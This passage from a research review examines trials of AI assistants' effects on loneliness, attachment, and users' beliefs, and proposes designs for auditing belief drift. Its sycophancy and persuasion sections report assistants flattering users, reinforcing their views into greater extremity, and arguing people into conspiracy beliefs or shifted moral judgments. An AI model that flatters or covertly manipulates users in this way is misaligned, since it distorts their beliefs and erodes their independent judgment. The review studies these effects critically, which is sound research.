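In a separate study, the same researchers let 500 people try all three styles, unlabeled and in random order, and choose one to continue with. A majority (54.6%) picked the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to report that it had understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. Letting users pick a style may therefore not reduce flattery. But participants exchanged only three messages with each version, and Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that preferences may weaken after a month.

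### Repeated use and personalization

In *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked with an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Each person was randomly assigned an assistant that had summaries of their earlier conversations, a profile based on a long questionnaire, or no personal information. Personalization had no significant effect on how close people felt to the assistant, how intimate they found the conversations, or how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it in a final task. In all three groups, people felt closer to the assistant with each session and rated it more competent and useful.

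The researchers conclude that repeated exposure mattered more than personalization. The comparison between groups supports the claim about personalization, at least over five days, but the claim about exposure is weaker because every group used an AI. Closeness might have increased because people got used to the questions or because the topics changed daily. The analysis also left out people who quit before the fifth session, who may have been the ones who disliked the assistant. A group that spent the same time writing a diary about its relationships would help separate these explanations.

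The researchers also report that two of the groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice. Their model compared final comfort with different sources of advice after adjusting for starting comfort, and such a model can produce a gap when nothing has changed. Imagine that people rate their comfort with AI at 5 and their comfort with acquaintances at 3, both before and after the study. The model gives each point of starting comfort a weight of 0.55:

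gap the model expects = 0.55 × (5 − 3) = 1.1

gap left over = (5 − 3) − 1.1 = 0.9

The remaining 0.9 points would look like an effect of the five days, although nobody's comfort had changed. The randomized comparison is more reliable. People whose assistant had a profile of them ended up more comfortable asking experts for advice than people whose assistant had no personal information (d = 0.29).

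The assistant's memory may have affected users' behavior without their noticing. The number of personal details in users' messages increased in every group, but it increased faster when the assistant remembered earlier conversations. The researchers did not plan this test in advance or correct it for the number of tests they ran, so the result is mainly a reason to count personal details in longer trials.

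### Two weeks without an assistant

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* tested the effect of giving up AI assistants. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. Most used it mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day.

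A browser extension blocked 36 assistant services and checked whether people had sent ChatGPT messages from any device. The researchers had to rely on people's own reports of whether they used other assistants on a phone. Of those who completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group had kept to their assignment.

The table gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations, with a negative number meaning a lower score in the 14-day group.

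| Outcome | When | Difference | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | During the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | During the two weeks | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | During the two weeks | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | During the two weeks | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent socializing | During the two weeks | +0.13 | No |
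| Daily time spent working | During the two weeks | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness | Two weeks later | −0.16 | Yes |
| Emotional state | Two weeks later | +0.08 | No |
| General well-being | Two weeks later | +0.07 | No |
| Problematic use of AI | Two weeks later | −0.12 | No |

Emotional state and general well-being did not differ significantly during the two weeks either. The difference in time spent socializing grew from day to day, but its average over the whole period was not significant.

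The researchers suggest that assistants replace small exchanges with other people. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT for a recipe may call her mother and get company as well as the recipe. When the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, participants explicitly mentioned in 7.7% of answers that they had turned to people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI. About 42% of answers described better social interactions, and another 42% described little or no change.

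The estimate for loneliness is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.19 to −0.01, calculated from the published estimate and p-value. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the one they found. A trial that is too small for the true effect will usually miss it, and any significant result it does find tends to exaggerate the effect. If the true effect were 0.05, only about one in five trials with this precision would find a significant difference, and each of those would report an effect of at least 0.09.

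The researchers also changed their main analysis from the registered comparison of the first and last surveys to one using all five surveys, which gives more precise results. A version closer to the original plan gave estimates of similar size in the same direction.

Participants knew which group they were in. A person who has given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel less lonely and answer accordingly. The one-day group was meant to reduce this problem and to keep dropout even, but by the end of the two weeks 26% of the one-day group had left, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. One reason may be that people in the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for keeping to their assignment, while people in the one-day group could earn only $5.71.

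### What remained two weeks later

Only 442 people answered the survey two weeks after the trial, 76% of the 14-day group and 66% of the one-day group. Whether the missing people could explain the result depends on how they differed from those who stayed. Let m₁₄ and m₁ be how much lonelier, in standard deviations, the missing people in the 14-day and one-day groups were than the people who stayed in the same group:

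effect for everyone = −0.16 + 0.24 × m₁₄ − 0.34 × m₁

If the missing people in both groups were 0.3 lonelier than the rest, the effect would be about −0.19, slightly larger than the published one. The effect would disappear only if the groups had lost different kinds of people, for example if the missing people were about 0.28 lonelier than the rest in the 14-day group and about 0.28 less lonely than the rest in the one-day group. That could happen if lonely people found two weeks without AI so unpleasant that they quit.

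After the trial, the 14-day group reported spending less time using AI than the one-day group (by 0.43 standard deviations). But the ChatGPT usage records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference in messages, sessions or minutes. The records may have been too variable, or too few, to reveal a real reduction, and they did not cover other assistants. People may also have overstated how much they had cut down. If so, they may have overstated how much less lonely they felt, since loneliness was also self-reported. The effect on loneliness could still last without a lasting drop in use, because a person may keep seeing the friends she contacted during the two weeks.

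Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, while minutes of daily use had no detectable effect. This fits the idea that assistants gradually replace the habit of asking other people. But people chose when to open their accounts, and early users may have jobs or personalities that make it easier to find company once the assistant is gone. To test whether length of use matters, researchers would have to randomize when people start.

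Users who would not give up AI for $40 a week could not take part, which probably excluded some of the most dependent. The results therefore describe fairly regular users who were willing to stop for that amount.

### Whether the trials conflict

One trial found that giving up AI reduced loneliness, while others found that AI had no effect on it. The trials made different comparisons, so most of these results can be true together.

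| Trial | Comparison | Loneliness or social life | Attachment or advice-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Different ways of using ChatGPT | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | No significant effect | Not compared |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmer or colder assistant | No significant effect | More attachment with the warmer one |
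| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Flattering or neutral assistant | Slightly less satisfaction with the flattering one | Smaller preference for friends and family with the flattering one |
| *Tailored to you* | Personalized or unpersonalized assistant | Not measured | No difference in closeness |
| *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* | Two weeks or one day without AI | Slightly less loneliness after two weeks | No significant difference in problematic use |

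The null results on warmth and on voice do not contradict the deactivation trial. If every kind of assistant displaced the same number of conversations with other people, a trial comparing two kinds would find no difference in loneliness, even though both groups were lonelier than they would have been without AI. The comparison of Replika with word games comes closer to contradicting the deactivation trial, but the Replika trial was so small that its margin of error was about 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect of deactivation on loneliness.

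Trials that assign a daily chat can also entirely miss how assistants displace contact with other people. Someone paid to chat for ten minutes adds a task to her day and may still ask a colleague for help with a spreadsheet, while an established ChatGPT user may have stopped asking colleagues months ago. People in these trials could also often use their own assistants outside the sessions. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a third of participants had already used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. If people with the cold version found warmth elsewhere, the difference between the groups would shrink.

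The effect of stopping also need not be the reverse of the effect of starting, as the experiment on X's feed algorithm showed. A two-week break may be refreshing because it interrupts a routine. If so, starting to use AI would not make a new user lonelier by the same amount. A trial with new users could test this, but as *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* points out, people who don't yet use AI are becoming harder to find.

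The trials agree more about dependence than they seem to. Warmth and flattery made people more willing to turn to AI but didn't make them feel better in general. This change in preference could lead to dependence but isn't the same thing. No trial in the table tested whether people lost the ability to do something without the assistant, and none assigned use for more than four weeks.

### How many people a trial needs

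If the true effect on loneliness is about 0.10 standard deviations, a trial has to be large to detect it. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

As in the formula for counting an assistant's replies, 1.96 and 0.84 stand for the 5% significance threshold and the 80% chance of detecting an effect. With d = 0.10, the result is 2 × 7.84 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.3, the size two of these trials planned for, requires only about 175 per group. Because d is squared, detecting an effect one-third as large requires nine times as many people.

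A survey before the trial reduces the number. Much of the variation in loneliness at the end comes from differences that already existed at the start, and researchers can subtract the part that the first survey predicts. If r is the correlation between a person's scores before and after, the required number shrinks by a factor of 1 − r²:

1,570 × (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 800 people per group

If 30% of participants then drop out, researchers must recruit more people to have 800 left:

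800 / 0.7 ≈ 1,140 people per group

The total is therefore about 2,280 people. Recruiting extra participants makes up for the lost precision but does not correct the bias that arises if the people who leave one group differ from those who leave the other.

The deactivation trial could detect an effect of 0.10 with 625 people because it measured loneliness five times. Its standard error was about 0.045, whereas a single survey without adjustment would have given about 0.08. A single survey would have needed nearly 2,000 people to match that precision. The trial's model allowed people to differ in their usual loneliness but not in how much two weeks without AI changed it. If people react differently, the true uncertainty is larger.

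Finding out who is affected most requires even more people. Suppose researchers want to know whether the effect is 0.10 larger for people with old accounts than for people with new ones. Each half of the sample gives a less precise estimate than the whole, and the difference between the two estimates combines the uncertainty of both. Detecting a 0.10 difference therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of 0.10, or about 4,560 per group after adjusting for the first survey and for dropout.

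### Encouraging use instead of assigning it

Few people would let researchers decide how much they use an assistant for a year. In an encouragement design, researchers instead make use easier or more attractive for a randomly chosen group, for example with a free subscription, and everyone still decides whether to use the assistant. Because only the encouragement is random, researchers compare everyone who received it with everyone who did not.

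Suppose 35% of people without the offer use the assistant every day, compared with 60% of people with it. The offer has moved a quarter of the group into daily use. If daily use raises loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, and the offer changes nothing for the other three-quarters, the average difference between the groups is:

0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025

Researchers can recover the effect on the people who changed their behavior by dividing the difference in the outcome by the difference in use:

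0.025 / (0.60 − 0.35) = 0.10

But they first have to detect the difference of 0.025. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an effect one-quarter as large needs 16 times as many people. The 1,570 per group becomes about 25,000, and the 1,140 that accounts for the first survey and 30% dropout becomes about 18,000.

The deactivation trial paid each participant $22.25 for completing all its surveys. At that price, two groups of 18,000 would cost about $800,000, not including any subscriptions. A university would find that hard to afford, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could afford it. If a stronger offer changed use for half of the people instead of a quarter, the sample would need to be only four times as large as in a trial where everyone follows the assignment.

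The division gives the right answer only if the offer affects loneliness solely by increasing daily use. A free subscription may not meet this condition, because it also gives a better model to people who already used the assistant every day. An email inviting people to "talk through your worries" may, even if they decline, remind them that they are lonely. Researchers also have to assume that the offer doesn't discourage anyone from daily use. If it moved some people into daily use and drove others away, the difference in use would no longer measure how many people had changed their behavior.

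Even when these assumptions hold, the result applies only to people the offer persuaded. It doesn't describe heavy users, who would have talked to the assistant every day anyway. To study them, researchers can encourage them to use the assistant less, for example by paying a random half of them for each evening they spend without it.

Companies could also randomize encouragement for a single feature. For example, an app could prompt half of its new users to turn on memory, then survey both halves a year later. OpenAI's offer of free subscriptions to as many as 200,000 researchers could allow a similar study. If more people applied than the company could accept and it chose by lottery, the applicants who lost would form a comparison group.

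## Whether beliefs drift over repeated conversations

A company that compared new users of an assistant with memory to new users of one without it could also ask both groups, a year later, what they believe. Experiments have shown that a single conversation can shift a belief for weeks, but researchers have hardly begun to test whether months of conversations shift it further. Researchers also use "drift" for several kinds of change, and an audit designed to find one kind can miss the others.

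### Five kinds of drift

Suppose two users rate their support for a nuclear power station from 0 to 100. One starts at 30 and the other at 70, and a year later they are at 40 and 60. Their average is 50 on both dates, so an audit that compared only averages would find no change, even though the gap between them has halved.

| Kind of drift | What the auditor calculates | Result for the two users |
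|---|---|---|
| Movement in one direction | Change in the average answer | None |
| Greater extremity | Change in the average distance from the midpoint | Falls from 20 to 10 |
| Convergence on the model's view | Change in the average distance from the assistant's own answer | Falls from 20 to 10 if the assistant answers 50, stays at 30 if it answers 80 |
| Greater certainty | Change in how sure people say they are | Unknown without a separate question |
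| Lower accuracy | Change in errors on questions with known answers | Does not apply to an opinion |

Users can become more alike without adopting the assistant's view. Suppose two users rate their agreement with a claim at 40 and 60 out of 100, and after repeated conversations both rate it at 50. If the assistant would answer 80, one user has moved 10 points toward its view and the other 10 points away. An auditor therefore has to ask the users and the assistant the same question.

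Some convergence also appears when nobody's view has changed. Answers vary a little by chance, so people who gave an unusually low answer tend to give a higher one next time. This is regression to the mean. If r is the correlation between two answers to the same question, and the average stays the same, then:

expected second answer = average + r × (first answer − average)

If the average answer is 50 and first and second answers correlate at 0.8, people who first answered 30 would average 34 the next time, and people who answered 70 would average 66. Chance would explain 4 of the 10 points that each user in the example moved. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI, the comparison group's before and after answers correlated at 0.94. The correlation would probably be lower over a year, so an audit of convergence needs a comparison group even more than a short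 experiment does.

### How long the effect of one conversation lasts

The best-known evidence comes from a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. People described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4, which argued against it. The researchers measured belief right afterward and again two months later. Belief fell by about 22%. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes this reduction as large and durable.

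In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated their original experiment with new participants to find out why the conversations change beliefs. Average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with a drop of 1.4 points among people who discussed something unrelated. In a companion experiment, the usual conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points, but a model told to persuade without facts or arguments lowered it by only 3.8. A single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. The researchers measured belief immediately afterward, so these results don't show how long the changes last.

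*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which models tried to persuade nearly 77,000 British adults, each on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed between 36% and 42% of the initial shift in opinion.

Changes in moral views may last at least as long. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas three times. Participants first answered alone. A week later, they discussed every dilemma with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences. Two weeks after that, they answered alone again. The researchers used the answers to estimate separately how much each person relied on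 rules and on consequences.

Right after the conversations, people who had talked to the rule-based version relied more on rules than the other group did (d = 0.90), and people who had talked to the version that weighed consequences relied more on consequences (d = 0.98). Two weeks later, these differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73, or 59% and 74% of their original size. Because participants were randomly assigned to a version, the versions probably caused the differences. But participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers instead of applying a new principle. Using new dilemmas in the last session would have distinguished between these explanations.

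*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a chatbot's effect on moral judgments grew over two weeks, but the data support only the claim that it persisted. The 53 participants rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot that secretly argued for a different rating. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and then to 6.81 at the follow-up. The last drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

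The design also makes regression to the mean a serious alternative explanation. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below, so it pushed ratings in the same direction that chance alone would move them. The comparison scenarios mixed high and low ratings, so these movements would largely cancel out in their average. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled this explanation out, but choosing the chatbot's direction at random would be a simpler remedy.

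*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) also included a two-month follow-up, measuring people's belief in misconceptions again 10 days and two months after a lesson. At two months, people who had discussed their misconception with an AI believed it about 20 points less than people who had a neutral AI conversation. Those who had read a textbook passage believed it about 12 points less than the neutral group. The gap between the AI and textbook groups had narrowed somewhat by then.

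Evidence on how long false beliefs induced by AI last is harder to collect. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) used the same kind of dialogue to argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Afterward, a second conversation corrected every false claim the model had made. Such a correction is ethically necessary, but it prevents a later survey from showing how long the false belief would have lasted without it.

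### Whether the shifts add up

Suppose each conversation moves a user's opinion by s points in the same direction, and a fraction r of any accumulated shift survives until the next one. After many conversations, the total shift levels off at:

s / (1 − r)

If each monthly conversation shifts a belief by 10 points (s = 10) and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next one, the total shift grows from 10 to 14 to 15.6 points and never passes 16.7. If the user has weekly conversations instead and the shift fades at the same rate, about 81% survives between conversations, and the limit rises to about 52 points. How often people return to a subject could therefore matter as much as how persuasive each conversation is.

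The calculation assumes that the tenth conversation moves people as much as the first, which seems unlikely if the assistant repeats its arguments. Its figures also come from models instructed to persuade, and ordinary assistants seem to move people less. *The AI's Poker Face* found that conversations shifted opinions without any such instruction, but the shifts in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) were modest compared with those that Hackenburg and colleagues produced.

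*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could help test whether each conversation has a smaller effect than the last. In the study, 770 Italians each discussed one subject, such as climate change, with the same model once a week for four weeks. After each session, they reported how much the conversation had changed their views. People don't always judge this accurately, however, and the study had no control group that answered the questions without having the conversations. The final data include only 29% of the 2,644 people who registered.

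### A month of help with false news

Rani and colleagues measured performance instead of relying on self-reports. They held sessions at the start of the study and two and four weeks later. In each session, participants (67 in total) judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, judged them again, and then judged new items alone.

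Participants were on average 21 percentage points more accurate after discussing an item than before, but their unaided judgment did not improve. They were 6.8 points less accurate without help at the start of the last session than at the start of the first (95% confidence interval −15.3 to +1.7). This interval makes a large improvement unlikely but does not establish a decline.

On the new items at the end of each session, accuracy fell by 15.3 points over the month, almost entirely because participants accepted more fakes. Rani and colleagues suspect growing reliance on the chatbot, but fatigue is also possible, since these items came last in a 40-minute session. They acknowledge that the study had no group doing the same tasks without AI, so it is unclear how much accuracy would have fallen anyway.

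Participants also agreed with the chatbot more as the month went on. Their agreement, measured by counting phrases such as "you're right", was 28.5% in the last session. The paper gives the starting figure as 20.9% in its results but 23.0% in a caption and the discussion, so the size of the rise is uncertain. The researchers had tested the chatbot beforehand and removed the items it got wrong, so agreeing with it was usually the right decision. The rise therefore need not mean that participants had become less critical. To detect blind trust, the researchers would have had to include items the chatbot got wrong and track how often participants objected over time.

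Eighteen of the 67 participants began as skeptics and ended the month more confident in the AI, and some of them said it had taught them to identify true information. The group's scores without the AI's help give little support to that claim, which is a good reason for auditors to test people's ability as well as ask them about it.

Experiments on how repeated conversations affect beliefs appear to stop at about a month. The two-month follow-ups on conspiracy theories and misconceptions came after a single conversation or lesson. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) surveyed participants again after at least a month, but they had not kept talking to the chatbot in between. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month experiment with 600 to 900 adults and has no results yet.

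*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) shows that such experiments are feasible. Researchers encouraged young Americans to follow five political or mostly apolitical creators for four and a half months. They recruited 4,716 people and surveyed them three times. Replacing the creators with an assistant would give the encouragement design described in the previous section, with beliefs as the outcome.

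### Whether agreement makes views more extreme

Most of these experiments tried to change people's minds. A sycophantic assistant instead reinforces what people already believe, so the likely danger is that their views become more extreme and more certain. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the reverse effect. Participants considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased. A one-sided selection of facts drove the change in attitudes, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A company could therefore make its assistant sound less flattering without making it less polarizing.

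*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, by contrast, found that a model could lower people's confidence in their political views, but there was no evidence that it could raise it. The study compared attempts to strengthen some people's views and weaken others' with a non-political conversation. The drop in confidence lasted for up to 21 days. People who are already nearly certain have little room to become more so, which may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Time may also matter. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, participants' certainty about personal problems stayed flat or fell slightly over three weeks, and the flattery group was no more certain than the neutral group.

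Here too, an average can hide movement in opposite directions. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), undirected conversations with a language model about financial misconceptions had no clear average effect (1.9 points, standard error 3.4). But they made people about 17 percentage points more likely to move at least 5 points further in the direction of their original belief. In conversations aimed at correcting the misconception, belief in it fell by about 49 points, and this kind of entrenchment did not increase.

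Hewitt and colleagues measured the spread of opinion among 4,088 Americans who discussed policy proposals with one of six models. The standard deviation of their answers rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, which was not significantly more than in a group that had talked about travel (p = 0.07). The rise is therefore weak evidence of polarization, and somewhat better evidence against the idea that one conversation with a popular model makes people think alike.

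### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) fear that users' beliefs will become uniform in the long run. They describe a loop in which a company trains a model on what users write, the model repeats their common beliefs with apparent authority, and users grow more confident in those beliefs and write accordingly. The company then trains the next model on that writing. Lock-in occurs when a belief becomes so dominant that contrary evidence no longer dislodges it.

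Their mathematical version has one model and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same quantity from their own noisy observations. The model gives each user's opinion a weight λ₁, and each user gives the model's opinion a weight λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Users don't realize that the model's opinion already contains theirs, so they count their own evidence twice. The group settles on a falsehood if:

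(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0.1, the product is 2 and the group locks in. If both weights are 0.05, the product is 0.25 and everyone eventually finds the truth.

Whether having millions of users makes the condition easy to meet depends on how the model combines their opinions. If it averages them, each user's weight is 1 / (N − 1), and the product is λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the model more than themselves, regardless of how many users there are. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to shrink as a group grows, and that fact-checking and sources of knowledge independent of users work against lock-in.

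They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1-nano, each with an opinion taken from a Reddit debate, repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarized what they all thought. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. Unlike real people, the simulated people received no new evidence from outside. They may also have been too compliant. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared 391 people with simulated counterparts on the kind of belief update that such simulations depend on, and found that the models simulated it poorly. Proma and colleagues had likewise found that most models follow other people's opinions too closely.

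The evidence from real users comes from an earlier release of WildChat, with 837,989 conversations over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. On their main measure, variety began to fall faster, or to rise more slowly, after each of three model updates. But over the whole year it fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant.

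Users can also ask about fewer subjects without changing their minds on any of them. Most WildChat users had a single conversation, so changes in who used it could explain much of the overall trend. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and call for randomized experiments.

Skeptics have mostly challenged the broader claim that AI will transform public opinion. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people will continue to read little political news and that lasting change at scale is difficult. This argument concerns how strongly each person responds, and it would not rule out slow convergence on subjects people rarely think about. Hewitt and colleagues found that six models from different companies influenced people in very similar ways, so users' views might shift similarly whichever assistant they chose.

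### Measuring beliefs over months

An auditor needs to ask about more than one opinion to detect these kinds of drift. A survey could cover 40 statements, including factual claims with known answers, and show each participant a different 10 each month. Everyone would respond to all 40 at the start and end. Rotating the statements makes it harder for people to remember their previous answers or guess which subject the researchers care about.

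Topics that a user never discusses with the assistant can serve as controls. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), participants researched two randomly chosen topics out of four, and the other two showed how their answers changed without research. Over a year, researchers could assign each person some topics to discuss every week and others to leave alone:

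effect of discussion = change on assigned topics − change on other topics

If a user's support moves by 8 points on topics they were assigned to discuss with the assistant and by 3 points on other topics, discussion accounts for 5 points. Topics must be assigned at random, because people who choose to ask about nuclear reactors may already have begun to doubt them. The subtraction also removes any effect that spreads to every topic, such as a general rise in certainty, so the study still needs a comparison group that doesn't use the assistant.

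Assigning topics at random lets researchers measure only the effect of being assigned a conversation. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) points out that this differs from the effect of what the conversation contained. If users whose assistant mentioned nuclear waste changed their minds most, this may be because users who were already worried about waste asked about it. To isolate the effect of the argument about waste, the auditor would have to make the assistant raise it with a random half of users.

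Each answer should come with a confidence rating from 0 to 100%. For factual claims, the auditor can combine confidence and accuracy in a single error score:

error = (stated probability that the claim is true − actual truth)²

The error in each answer is the squared difference between the user's confidence and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If a user goes from 60% to 90% sure of a false claim, the error rises from 0.36 to 0.81, but a yes-or-no question would record the same wrong answer both times. Participants should answer without the assistant open, and some claims should be new, so that the test measures their own judgment.

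National polls with the same questions can show whether everyone's opinion moved, for example after a reactor accident. They can't replace a comparison group, because the public uses assistants too. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally. If assistants had moved the whole country by 5 points, participants who also moved by 5 points would appear unaffected.

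### When a change of mind is learning

Measuring how much a user's opinion changes doesn't show whether they came to support a power station more by learning how its cooling system works or by believing an invented statistic. Hewitt and colleagues propose to tell good influence from bad by comparing it with deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. Researchers record their opinions before and after. Across 65 proposals, including one to encourage new nuclear plants, average opinion tended to shift in similar directions after conversations with AI and after deliberation. People who had talked to the AI about travel showed no such pattern.

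People can accept this standard without agreeing on which policy is right. But someone has to choose the experts and the reading material, and the results go out of date. An assistant may also know something that the citizens did not. Hewitt and colleagues note that similar results do not prove similar reasoning. Deliberation brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, whereas the AI conversations did not.

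When facts can settle a question, an auditor can check whether users' beliefs became more accurate and whether the assistant's claims were true. Both checks are necessary. Costello and colleagues' results suggest that evidence changes minds, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. True claims can also mislead if the assistant leaves out important evidence. After the final survey, the auditor could show participants the strongest evidence that the assistant left out and ask again, to see whether they abandon views that depended on the omission.

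Moral questions rarely have answers that an auditor can check, so how a user's view changed matters more than whether it is correct. The two groups in Lyu and colleagues' study came to weigh rules and consequences differently because of instructions that someone else had written. One test is whether an influence persists when users are told about it. Costello and colleagues told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and belief still fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than the usual 10.9. An auditor could run the same comparison on an assistant's moral advice by telling a random half of users which principle the advice favors. If only the uninformed half adopted the principle, the assistant's influence would depend on users not knowing about it.
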